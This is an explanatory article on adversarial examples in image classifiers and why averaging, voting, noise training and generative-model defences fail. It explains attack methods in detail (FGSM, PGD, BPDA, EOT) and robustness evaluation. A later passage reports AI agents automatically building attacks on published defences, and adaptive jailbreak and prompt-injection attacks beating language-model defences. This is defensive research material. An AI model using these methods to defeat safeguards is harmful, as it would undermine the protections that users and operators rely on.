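# Averaging, voting, noise training and generative models as defences against adversarial examples

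## Adversarial examples and the ordinary remedies first proposed for them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, someone alters the pixels of a correctly classified photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the same model then gives a different answer with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published attacks on neural networks earlier that year, and work on fooling spam filters goes back to at least 2004.

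Researchers first tried remedies that already worked against ordinary mistakes. Four recur in the early literature: averaging the predictions of many models, having one model classify the same image several times and taking a vote, training with random noise, and modelling the distribution of real images rather than only the boundaries between classes. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2013 paper, tried all four and by 2015 was listing them as failures.

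### Classifiers, attacks and budgets

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image, represented as a list of numbers, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 784 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, is 3,072 numbers. Most classifiers compute a probability for each label and return the most likely one. The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an image x whose true label is y. It is near zero when the model gives y a probability close to one, and grows as that probability falls.

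Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the input x. The attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, also computes this one. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r, by Euclidean length, that made f(x + r) equal to a wrong label of their choice while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser, which was slow.

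The term has since widened. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, preferred to define adversarial examples by the attacker's intention, so they need not be small changes to anything and need not succeed. If only successes counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%. Most experiments still use small changes to correctly classified images, because arbitrary images have no labels, but an image close to a labelled one can safely be given the same label. Goodfellow called this a toy game that is good for basic research, because it is clear and difficult, but a poor model of real security problems.

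The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Under the L-infinity norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which no change within the budget produces a wrong answer. No one can check every permitted change, so researchers report the share still classified correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, and a better attack can only lower that figure. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a standard CIFAR-10 network had 94.78% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy at the usual L-infinity budget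 of 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255.

Results also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and any defence around it. A black-box attacker knows less, perhaps only the model's outputs, though authors use the term for different degrees of access. Such an attacker can often build a substitute model, attack that, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Goodfellow's 2018 lecture added that results depend on who moves first, which papers often leave unstated. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. An attacker who moves second can study the defence and adapt to it, which Goodfellow regarded as the main reason the problem was still unsolved.

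### The linear account

Researchers first guessed that adversarial examples were caused by the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps made worse by too little model averaging and regularisation (penalties and tricks that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that the networks are too linear.

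A single linear unit multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, giving w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the image, the output becomes w·x + w·η. When each element of η can be at most ε in size, the attacker raises the output most by moving every pixel by exactly ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every term in w·η then raises the output, and with n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the total rise is ε·m·n.

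The effect of a perturbation on the output grows with the number of pixels, even when the budget ε stays the same. If the weights average 0.05 in size, a perturbation with ε = 0.25 shifts the output for a 784-pixel MNIST digit by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784, or about 9.8. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 input values, and changing each by only 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, shifts the output by about 53.

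Goodfellow and colleagues first tested this on logistic regression, which is a single linear unit followed by a squashing function. A model trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after the worst-case change at ε = 0.25, so a model does not have to be deep to have this problem.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as if it were linear close to the image. To a first approximation, a change η raises the loss by the sum of each pixel's gradient times that pixel's change. Under an L-infinity budget each product is largest when the pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives

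η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs one gradient computation and no search. The predicted rise in the loss is again ε·m·n, where m is now the mean absolute value of the gradient's elements.

The method worked well enough to count as evidence for the idea behind it. The MNIST test used ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits easy to read. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A network of the same kind misclassified 0.94% of the unaltered test digits. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the adversarial examples. The 89.4% error rate is the undefended baseline for the early tests of averaging, noise and generative models. It comes from a single-step attack,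 which is mild by later standards.

The linear account has not held up as a complete explanation. A unit's ordinary output can also grow with the number of pixels, so ε·m·n alone does not determine whether the shift is enough to change the answer. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the formal argument unconvincing and described classes of images on which linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples. They proposed instead that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it lies close to the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, pointed to adversarial examples that violate local linearity and to less linear classifiers that are no more robust. Salvatore and colleagues add that if linearity were the full explanation, attacks that take many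 small steps should not beat FGSM by as much as they do.

There is still no agreed replacement. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They report that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of that class spread over roughly 10 by the same measure. On their account, almost any image is therefore close to images that the network would confidently assign to each of the other classes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trace the problem to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. On ordinary inputs few features are active and the overlaps do little harm, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that the overlaps add up. The arithmetic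 is close to that of the 2014 explanation, in which many small contributions are also chosen to point the same way. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition came with more vulnerability and that training for robustness reduced superposition. In a realistic image network they could test only the effect of robustness training on superposition, and only through a proxy. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to create the vulnerability, and they present their account as a complement to earlier explanations.

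### Why remedies for ordinary error looked promising

Each of the four remedies has a good record against errors that no adversary has caused. Two networks trained from different random starting points tend to make different errors, and averaging their outputs cancels some of the errors they don't share. A model that misclassifies one crop of an image may classify another correctly, so voting over several crops helps to the extent that the errors are independent. Training on noisy copies of images teaches a model to ignore small random variation. A generative model, which learns how real images are distributed, could in principle tell real images from fake ones and be confident only about the real ones.

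An early hypothesis about adversarial examples made these remedies look even more promising. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets of very low probability, scattered through the space of images as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. If so, a small random nudge should move an image out of its pocket, and a second model should have its pockets elsewhere. But when Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit steadily along the FGSM direction, the wrong answers persisted over a long continuous stretch, so the direction of the change mattered far more than the exact point. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, also found that adversarial changes mostly survive added random noise, and concluded that the blind spots are fairly large.

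Whatever causes adversarial examples, a remedy may make harmful changes to an image much rarer and still leave enough of them for an attacker to find. Ordinary test error measures how often a model fails on images chosen without regard to its weaknesses, so such a remedy may improve average performance a good deal. Robust accuracy depends on the worst case, because an attacker can search the permitted changes for one that works and then submit it as often as they like.

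Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to 0%. The attack enlarged each change until it succeeded, so the 0% was guaranteed, and the informative result is how small the changes were.

### The lists of failed defences

In August 2015 Goodfellow gave a ninety-minute lecture on adversarial examples at the Deep Learning Summer School in Montreal. His slides sorted the "failed defenses" partly by why they failed. They grouped ensembles, which average the outputs of several models or put them to a vote, with "voting after multiple saccades", a saccade being a quick jump of the eye from one point to another. He attributed both failures to transfer, meaning that an image that fools one model or one glimpse tends to fool the others. The slides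 listed resistance to noise, generative modelling and denoising autoencoders separately.

A denoising autoencoder is a network that learns to restore a clean image from a noisy copy. Its place on the list is consistent with results Gu and Rigazio had reported the year before. Their autoencoder removed a large part of existing adversarial changes, but when they attacked the autoencoder and the classifier together as one network, even smaller changes fooled it.

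Goodfellow (2016) repeated most of the list, without the grouping, in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at Berkeley that October. The lecture included ensembles, "multiple glimpses", generative pretraining and the autoencoder, with separate entries for adding noise during training and at test time. It also listed error-correcting codes, various non-linear units, and two standard regularisers, weight decay and dropout. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for KDnuggets, Goodfellow named all four remedies in a single sentence as strategies tested without success.

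The evidence for the entries is uneven, and slides and a one-sentence verdict are weak support. The 2014 paper reports experiments on an ensemble, noise during training and a generative model, with an error rate for each that can be compared with the 89.4% baseline. Neither that paper, the article nor the Berkeley slides give a figure for voting over several glimpses of one image.

The 2014 paper also developed adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples against the current state of the model throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Researchers later measured other remedies against it, and Salvatore and colleagues still described it as the dominant defence in 2026.

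## How a defence is tested against an attacker who knows it

The early error rates for ensembles, noise and generative models were measured with FGSM, a one-step attack that follows the same procedure against every model. A defence that lowers the error rate on FGSM images may have removed the weakness, or may only have made that particular attack less effective. To tell which, researchers have to test the defence against an attacker who can study it and adapt the attack to it.

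Goodfellow argued in 2018 that whoever moves second has the advantage. His example of an attacker who has to move first was a website that uses a text CAPTCHA, a distorted word meant to keep out automated visitors. The website has to choose its distortion in advance, and neural networks have been able to read such words since 2013. A defender who moves first has a much harder task than one who moves second. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out that the defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single working attack refutes the defence.

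In a white-box test, the defender chooses a defence first, and the attacker then attacks it knowing how it works. The attacker still does not know which random numbers a randomised defence will draw. An attack designed for a particular defence is called adaptive, and most adaptive attacks on image classifiers are variations on one method.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and computes a new gradient at each one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) set out the procedure in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Under an L-infinity budget, the attack starts from a random point x₀ near the original image and repeats

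xᵢ₊₁ = Proj_B(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y))).

Here L is the loss, α is the step size and B is the set of images within the budget. Proj_B returns the image to B by clipping every pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Under an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens the total change if it exceeds ε. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for 100 to 10,000 steps, until further steps brought no improvement.

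PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many failures to a badly chosen step size or to the usual training loss, cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the true class approaches one, and a computer eventually rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying all the model's class scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its answers. One CIFAR-10 defence kept about 80% accuracy against PGD with cross-entropy, but its accuracy fell to about 45% when Croce and Hein switched to a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.

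### Hidden gradients and how attackers recover them

That defence is a case of gradient masking, which hides the gradient from the attacker but doesn't correct the model's errors. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives a thought experiment. A classifier that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" reveals which small changes make "cat" more likely. If its owner switches it to report only the most likely class, "airplane", a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. But the switch doesn't change which images the model classifies as cats.

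The attacker can often find those images by building them against a substitute model that does have a useful gradient, since they often transfer to the defended model. If the attacker can query the defended model, they can train the substitute on its outputs, and Goodfellow notes that transfer improves as the copy becomes more accurate. An attacker who cannot send queries can look for images that fool several substitutes at once. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that Goodfellow's lecture reproduces, images built against four networks reduced a fifth network's accuracy to at most 6%.

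Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design, and identified three causes. Some defences contain a step with no usable derivative, some use randomness, and some run a long loop of computation that makes gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues matched each cause with an attack technique.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no usable derivative. Suppose a defence first cleans the image with a function g, perhaps by rounding each pixel to one of a few brightness levels, and then classifies the result with a network f. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient of f(g(x)) is useless. But cleaning is meant to leave the image looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1. At an image x̂ this gives

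∇ₓf(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓf(x) at g(x̂).

The attacker runs the full defence forwards and leaves out the rounding only when computing the gradient. If a step changes the image more than rounding does, the attacker replaces it in the gradient computation with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues found that also using the smooth function in the forward pass worked far less well, and against one defence did not work at all.

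Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. Let f_r(x) be the output of a defence whose random choices are r, such as a random crop or a pattern of added noise. A gradient computed from a single draw may point in a direction that helps only for that crop. The attacker therefore aims at the average output over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from n independent draws:

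∇ₓE_r[f_r(x)] = E_r[∇ₓf_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓf_rᵢ(x).

PGD can then use this estimate in place of the ordinary gradient. Each step requires n gradient computations, and Croce and Hein used n = 20.

Athalye and colleagues attacked defences that run long loops by changing the variable over which the attack searches. If a defence repeatedly adjusts an image until it looks like a natural one, the attacker can write images as h(z), where h is a smooth function that produces only images the adjustment would leave unchanged. The attack then searches over z and doesn't have to differentiate through the loop.

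### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

At ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, nine defences claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues tried these attack techniques on all nine. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of them completely and one partly, while staying within the perturbation limit set in each defence's paper. Without any adversarial training that their designers had proposed adding, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their robustness below what had been claimed.

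In response, more researchers began testing their defences against adaptive attacks. By Tramèr and colleagues' account, almost no defence papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team then took thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been published with an adaptive evaluation, and circumvented every one. For most of them, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended baseline, so the defence added no robustness. The team chose each defence to illustrate a different idea, so the result does not estimate how often published defences fail. But they reported every defence on their original list, and the designers of all but one accepted that the attacks worked; those of the remaining one did not reply.

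The 2020 attacks used only known techniques, unlike the 2018 attacks, which had needed new ones. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was how people used the existing techniques. Designers often took an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence and ran it unchanged on their own defence. Others maximised a loss that did not match the attacker's goal, so even a perfect optimiser could have reached the highest loss without causing an error.

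The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the whole defence at once where they could, including any preprocessing, or targeted the one or two components that a complicated defence depended on. Against defences that try to detect altered images, they often changed the input until the network's internal representation of it matched that of a natural image from another class. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

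### Signs of a faulty test

A reader of a defence paper can sometimes see that an attack has failed without building a better one. Athalye and colleagues list results that should not occur if an attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker could simply ignore the extra knowledge.
- Random sampling, with perhaps 100,000 tries per image, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
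- A much larger budget does not produce many more errors.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited, although the attacker could then replace the image with a picture of something else.

A spiky loss surface is another sign. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the predictions change abruptly and the gradient at one point does not predict the loss a short distance away. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Croce and Hein tested it, one gradient-based attack found no adversarial examples, and two others reduced accuracy to 40% and 32%. A random search that used no gradients reduced it to 20%, so the defence also showed the second sign on the list.

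These signs can expose a bad test, but a test without them may still be bad. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) collected common errors into a checklist for designers, but Croce and Hein found that some researchers who had tried to follow its advice still overestimated the robustness of their defences.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct check, similar to a unit test in software. They plant an adversarial example in the model and see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, they sample many slightly altered copies from well inside the budget and one or more from its outer edge. They then replace only the defended network's last layer with a new one trained to separate the inner copies from the edge copies. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every edge copy is within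 the budget but gets a different answer, so it is an adversarial example. They then run the original attack on the modified model. If it fails, the attack is inadequate, because an adversarial example is known to exist.

The planted examples must be neither too easy nor too hard to find. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. They then run a purely random search with about the same number of tries. If the random search does as well, the attack's success is not evidence that the attack is strong.

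The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen peer-reviewed defences failed the test, because their attacks found the planted example for fewer than 95% of images. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defences, so those results mainly confirm that the test detects bad evaluations. The other two are stronger evidence because nobody had broken them before. For one, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to a coding error that let parts of the model keep changing during the attack. After they fixed the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence used a detector that the original attack did not target. An attack on both the classifier and the detector cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

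The test also passed two faulty evaluations. One team had set its attack to move away from the model's own prediction instead of the true label, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test missed this error because the modified model makes no mistakes on unaltered images. It missed the other fault because the planted examples were too easy to find. The procedure also assumes a network with a standard final layer. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that the procedure may be hard or impossible to adapt to classifiers that choose a class by its likelihood under a generative model.

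### AutoAttack and other fixed suites

Croce and Hein tried to automate the testing. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses the gap between the top scores divided by a wider gap among them, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, is the random search that did best against k-Winners-Take-All.

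Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 models without random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, by more than ten percentage points for 13 models and more than thirty for eight. The exception was within 0.03 points of its published figure. They added EOT to test nine randomised defences and found lower accuracy than reported for all of them.

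Croce and Hein recommended their AutoAttack suite as a "minimal test", and a defence that passes may still be weak. The suite runs the same attacks on every model, so it does not substitute a differentiable approximation for an unusual preprocessing step or identify the component a defence depends on. Zimmermann and colleagues found two defences whose robustness had been greatly reduced by individual attacks from the suite, even though those attacks failed the unit test. Better attacks on both defences therefore probably exist.

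AutoAttack also reports accuracy at only one budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) estimated robust accuracy at every budget by searching for the smallest successful change to each image. They combined several such attacks into a suite and compared it with AutoAttack on 13 models they had not used to design the suite. When allowed the most computation, the suite matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 models under the L2 norm and on 10 under L-infinity. The gain under L-infinity was small because AutoAttack already came within two percent of the best result their whole pool of attacks could achieve.

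The choice of budget mattered more. On CIFAR-10, varying the L2 budget moved 17 of 20 defences by at least five places in the ranking, so a model may be the most robust at only one value of ε. All the models in the study were adversarially trained, so the results are weak evidence of how a fixed suite of attacks performs on more unusual defences.

### Automated attackers in 2025 and 2026

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, too, can adapt attacks to a defence. An agent here is a language model that can write code, run it and act on the results. The benchmark contains 75 implementations of image defences. Of these, 51 come from real research code, and 24 are published defences rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and a defence counts as broken if the agent brings robust accuracy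 below half of clean accuracy.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that follows the steps a human expert would take: get the defence running, make it differentiable, check with FGSM that the gradient is useful, and extend the attack to PGD. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 research defences running and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11. When a defence obscured its gradients, the agent never found the remedy. It once wrote its own substitute gradient, as BPDA requires, but the substitute only added up the pixel values. Other failures had little to do with security. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks.

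Those results date from March 2025. In the final version that July, Carlini and colleagues report that their agents together broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the course versions. The best single model for research code, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the course versions. These mid-2025 scores are a lower bound on what agents can do now. In the March tests, the attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a designer has little reason to skip them before publishing.

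Defences for language models have repeated much of this history. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs that were given little computing power and not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that were adapted to the defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. They judged adaptive testing in this field to be worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier.

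On images, algorithms that need little compute, such as PGD, find adversarial examples far better than any person could. On text, however, Nasr and colleagues found that skilled people still often outperformed automated methods. Their evaluation included a competition with more than 500 participants.

Agents now do some of that work. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes coding assistants that read the code of three published prompt-injection defences, worked out their hidden assumptions and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed new attack algorithms without human involvement, testing each idea and building on the results. These algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones. These results weaken the 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, at least where a script can score each attempt, as it can for image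 classifiers. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for testing any new defence.

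## Averaging independently trained models

The case for ensembles rests on the hypothesis that adversarial examples exploit quirks specific to each model. If so, when an attacker fools one network, the other networks in the average should outweigh its error. Goodfellow and colleagues stated this hypothesis in order to test it.

Averaging could help by removing weaknesses that the members don't share, so how much it helps depends on how alike they are. It doesn't hide anything from the attacker, which can be shown in one line of algebra.

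### Attacking the average

Suppose an ensemble has k members, and member i gives the true class a probability pᵢ(x). The ensemble reports the average, p̄(x), and its gradient is the average of the members' gradients, as in EOT:

∇ₓp̄(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓpᵢ(x).

A white-box attacker can therefore compute each member's gradient, average them, and run FGSM or PGD as if the ensemble were one large network. Each step takes k times as much computation as it would against a single member, but the defender also has to run k networks to classify an image.

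Attackers usually raise the loss, −log p̄, rather than lower the probability directly. The gradient of that loss is

∇ₓ(−log p̄) = Σᵢ (pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ) ∇ₓ(−log pᵢ).

The ensemble's loss gradient weights each member's loss gradient in proportion to the probability that member still assigns to the true class, so the attack concentrates on the members it has not yet fooled. A majority vote has no useful gradient, but the attacker can follow the gradient of the averaged probabilities and check whether the resulting example fools the vote.

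### A linear example

Let each member be a single linear unit with weights wᵢ = s + uᵢ, where s is the same in every member and uᵢ is random, with mean zero, and independent of the others. The average of k members has weights s + ū, where ū is the average of the uᵢ. Averaging leaves s unchanged, but the typical size of ū is smaller than that of a single uᵢ by a factor of √k.

This example uses the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and a budget of ε = 0.25. Every entry of s is 0.05 in size, and every entry of uᵢ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.05. Averaging twelve members reduces that standard deviation to 0.05/√12, or about 0.014. The table gives the expected shift in the output for several attacks.

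| The attacker follows the signs of | One model (k = 1) | Twelve models averaged (k = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| the shared part s | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| the full weights of the model or ensemble | 11.4 | 9.8 |
| one member's weights | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| the full weights, if nothing were shared | 7.8 | 2.3 |

Averaging twelve models reduces by 14% the shift that the best attack can cause, and adding more models would give almost no further reduction. An attacker who knows only one of the models does worse, because part of the attack targets weights specific to that model, but still causes most of the shift.

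An ensemble like the one in the last row would be useless, even though averaging appears to succeed there. In this model, the private parts are random and carry no information about the class, so the members' accuracy has to come from the part they share. An attack on the shared part therefore targets what makes them accurate.

### The twelve-network test

Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST, varying only the random seed. The seed determined the initial weights, the training images used at each step, and which units dropout switched off during training. They then ran an FGSM attack at ε = 0.25.

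The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attack followed the gradient of the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it followed the gradient of one member, compared with 89.4% for a single network. The paper gives no spread over repeated runs, so the ensemble may not be worse than one network, but it is clearly not much better. Following one member's gradient fooled the ensemble of twelve almost as often as following the whole ensemble's gradient, as the linear example would suggest if the shared part is large.

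The twelve networks had the same architecture and training data, so the test does not show whether a more varied set would have done better. Experiments on transfer give some indication, because an image that fools many different models will also fool their average.

### How far adversarial examples transfer

The earliest measurements of how often adversarial examples fool other models were mixed. Szegedy and colleagues found the smallest image changes that fooled each of six MNIST models, then tested the changed images on the other five. Images built for one linear classifier fooled another 87.1% of the time. Images built for a small neural network fooled a larger one only 6.6% of the time, and images built for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time.

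Szegedy and colleagues also split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. The smallest changes that fooled a network trained on one half caused error rates of only 5% to 8% on networks trained on the other. Random noise of the same size caused error rates of about 2.4%, barely above the networks' ordinary error. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel (root mean square), the error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3%. When transferred between two networks trained on the same half, the enlarged changes caused error rates of 96% and 98%.

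The smallest change that fools one network stops as soon as it crosses that network's boundary, and another network's boundary may lie just beyond it. The figures for these changes may therefore make adversarial examples look more specific to individual networks than they are. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured the distance between two networks' boundaries on MNIST in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). In the direction of the attack, one network's boundary was on average 1.64 away from the image in L2 distance, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. A change about a fifth larger than the minimum would usually cross both.

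*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in larger networks. It used 100 photographs that five well-known networks all classified correctly, taken from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Adversarial changes of about 1.3 brightness steps out of 255 (root mean square) reduced the attacked network's accuracy to 0% but left the others at 84% to 100%. With changes of about 23 steps, the others fell to between 5% and 39%. Random noise of that size left them at 67% to 86%.

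In the four-network experiment that Goodfellow's lecture reproduces, Liu and colleagues lowered the average probability that the four networks gave to the true class, so their method of strengthening transfer also directly attacks an averaging defence. With changes of about 17 steps, all four networks misclassified every image. A fifth network, not used to build the images, kept at most 2% accuracy when it was a ResNet, like two of the four, and 5% or 6% when it was not. Attackers have since improved the technique. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, a 2022 paper, reports a success rate above 98.6%, averaged over the four networks used to build the images and three others that had been trained on images transferred from other models.

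Making another network give a particular wrong answer is harder than making it give any wrong answer. When Liu and colleagues built images against one network to produce a chosen label, another network gave that label at most 4% of the time. When they built images against four networks, using larger changes, a fifth network gave the chosen label 11% to 46% of the time. This difficulty offers some protection against an attacker who cannot see the model, but little against one who can, since the four attacked networks gave the chosen label for 63% to 99% of the images.

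Models often predict the same wrong label even when the attacker hasn't chosen a target. Goodfellow and colleagues built FGSM images for a maxout network and tested them on a linear softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. On ImageNet, where each image has 999 possible wrong labels, Liu and colleagues found agreement rates of 13% to 40% between pairs of networks. Agreement matters for an ensemble because differing errors would split the wrong votes and might let the true class win.

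Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ran the closest modern counterpart to the twelve-network test in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, again varying only the seed, and searched for a single change that would cause 20 images of one class to be misclassified as another. Changes to the pixels worked on unseen networks about as well as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well, while changes to a network's internal representation mostly failed to transfer. A new seed therefore seems to alter how a network represents an image much more than which images it gets wrong. The limits on the size of the changes were far above the usual 8/255, so the experiment doesn't show that very small changes transfer equally well.

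### Explanations of transfer and what they imply for averaging

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account explains transfer by proposing that networks all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data, and that this classifier is much the same whichever sample of the data one uses. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow illustrated this with two logistic regression models that had learned similar weights from different subsets of 3s and 7s. If the linear account is right, the shared part s is large, and averaging can remove very little.

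The linear explanation of transfer also implies that different networks' gradients should point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues found that on ImageNet they were nearly perpendicular. The average cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. They concluded that the linear explanation does not hold for these models. The gradients may still have something in common, since two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.003. This comparison is rough because image gradients are not random directions.

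Gradients at nearly right angles partly cancel when averaged, so an ensemble of networks with such gradients should resist a one-step attack better than a single network does. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that a one-step attack on the average of four networks left individual members with 1% to 17% accuracy, while a 100-step attack with changes of about the same size left every member at 0%. Recomputing the gradient at each step lets the attacker find a change that fools all four networks, so a test that uses only a one-step attack such as FGSM can make averaging look more robust than it is.

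Tramèr and colleagues explained why adversarial examples transfer between models by the size of the region that contains them. They looked for many orthogonal attack directions, each of which was enough to fool the model. Under a linear approximation, if an attack needs only a fraction α of the rise in loss that the full gradient direction would give, up to 1/α² such directions exist. For a fully connected MNIST network, they found about 44 per image on average, and about 25 of those also fooled a second network. With convolutional networks, they found about 15, of which only two transferred. The more directions two models' adversarial regions span, the more likely the regions are to overlap, and averaging fails where the regions of enough of the averaged models overlap.

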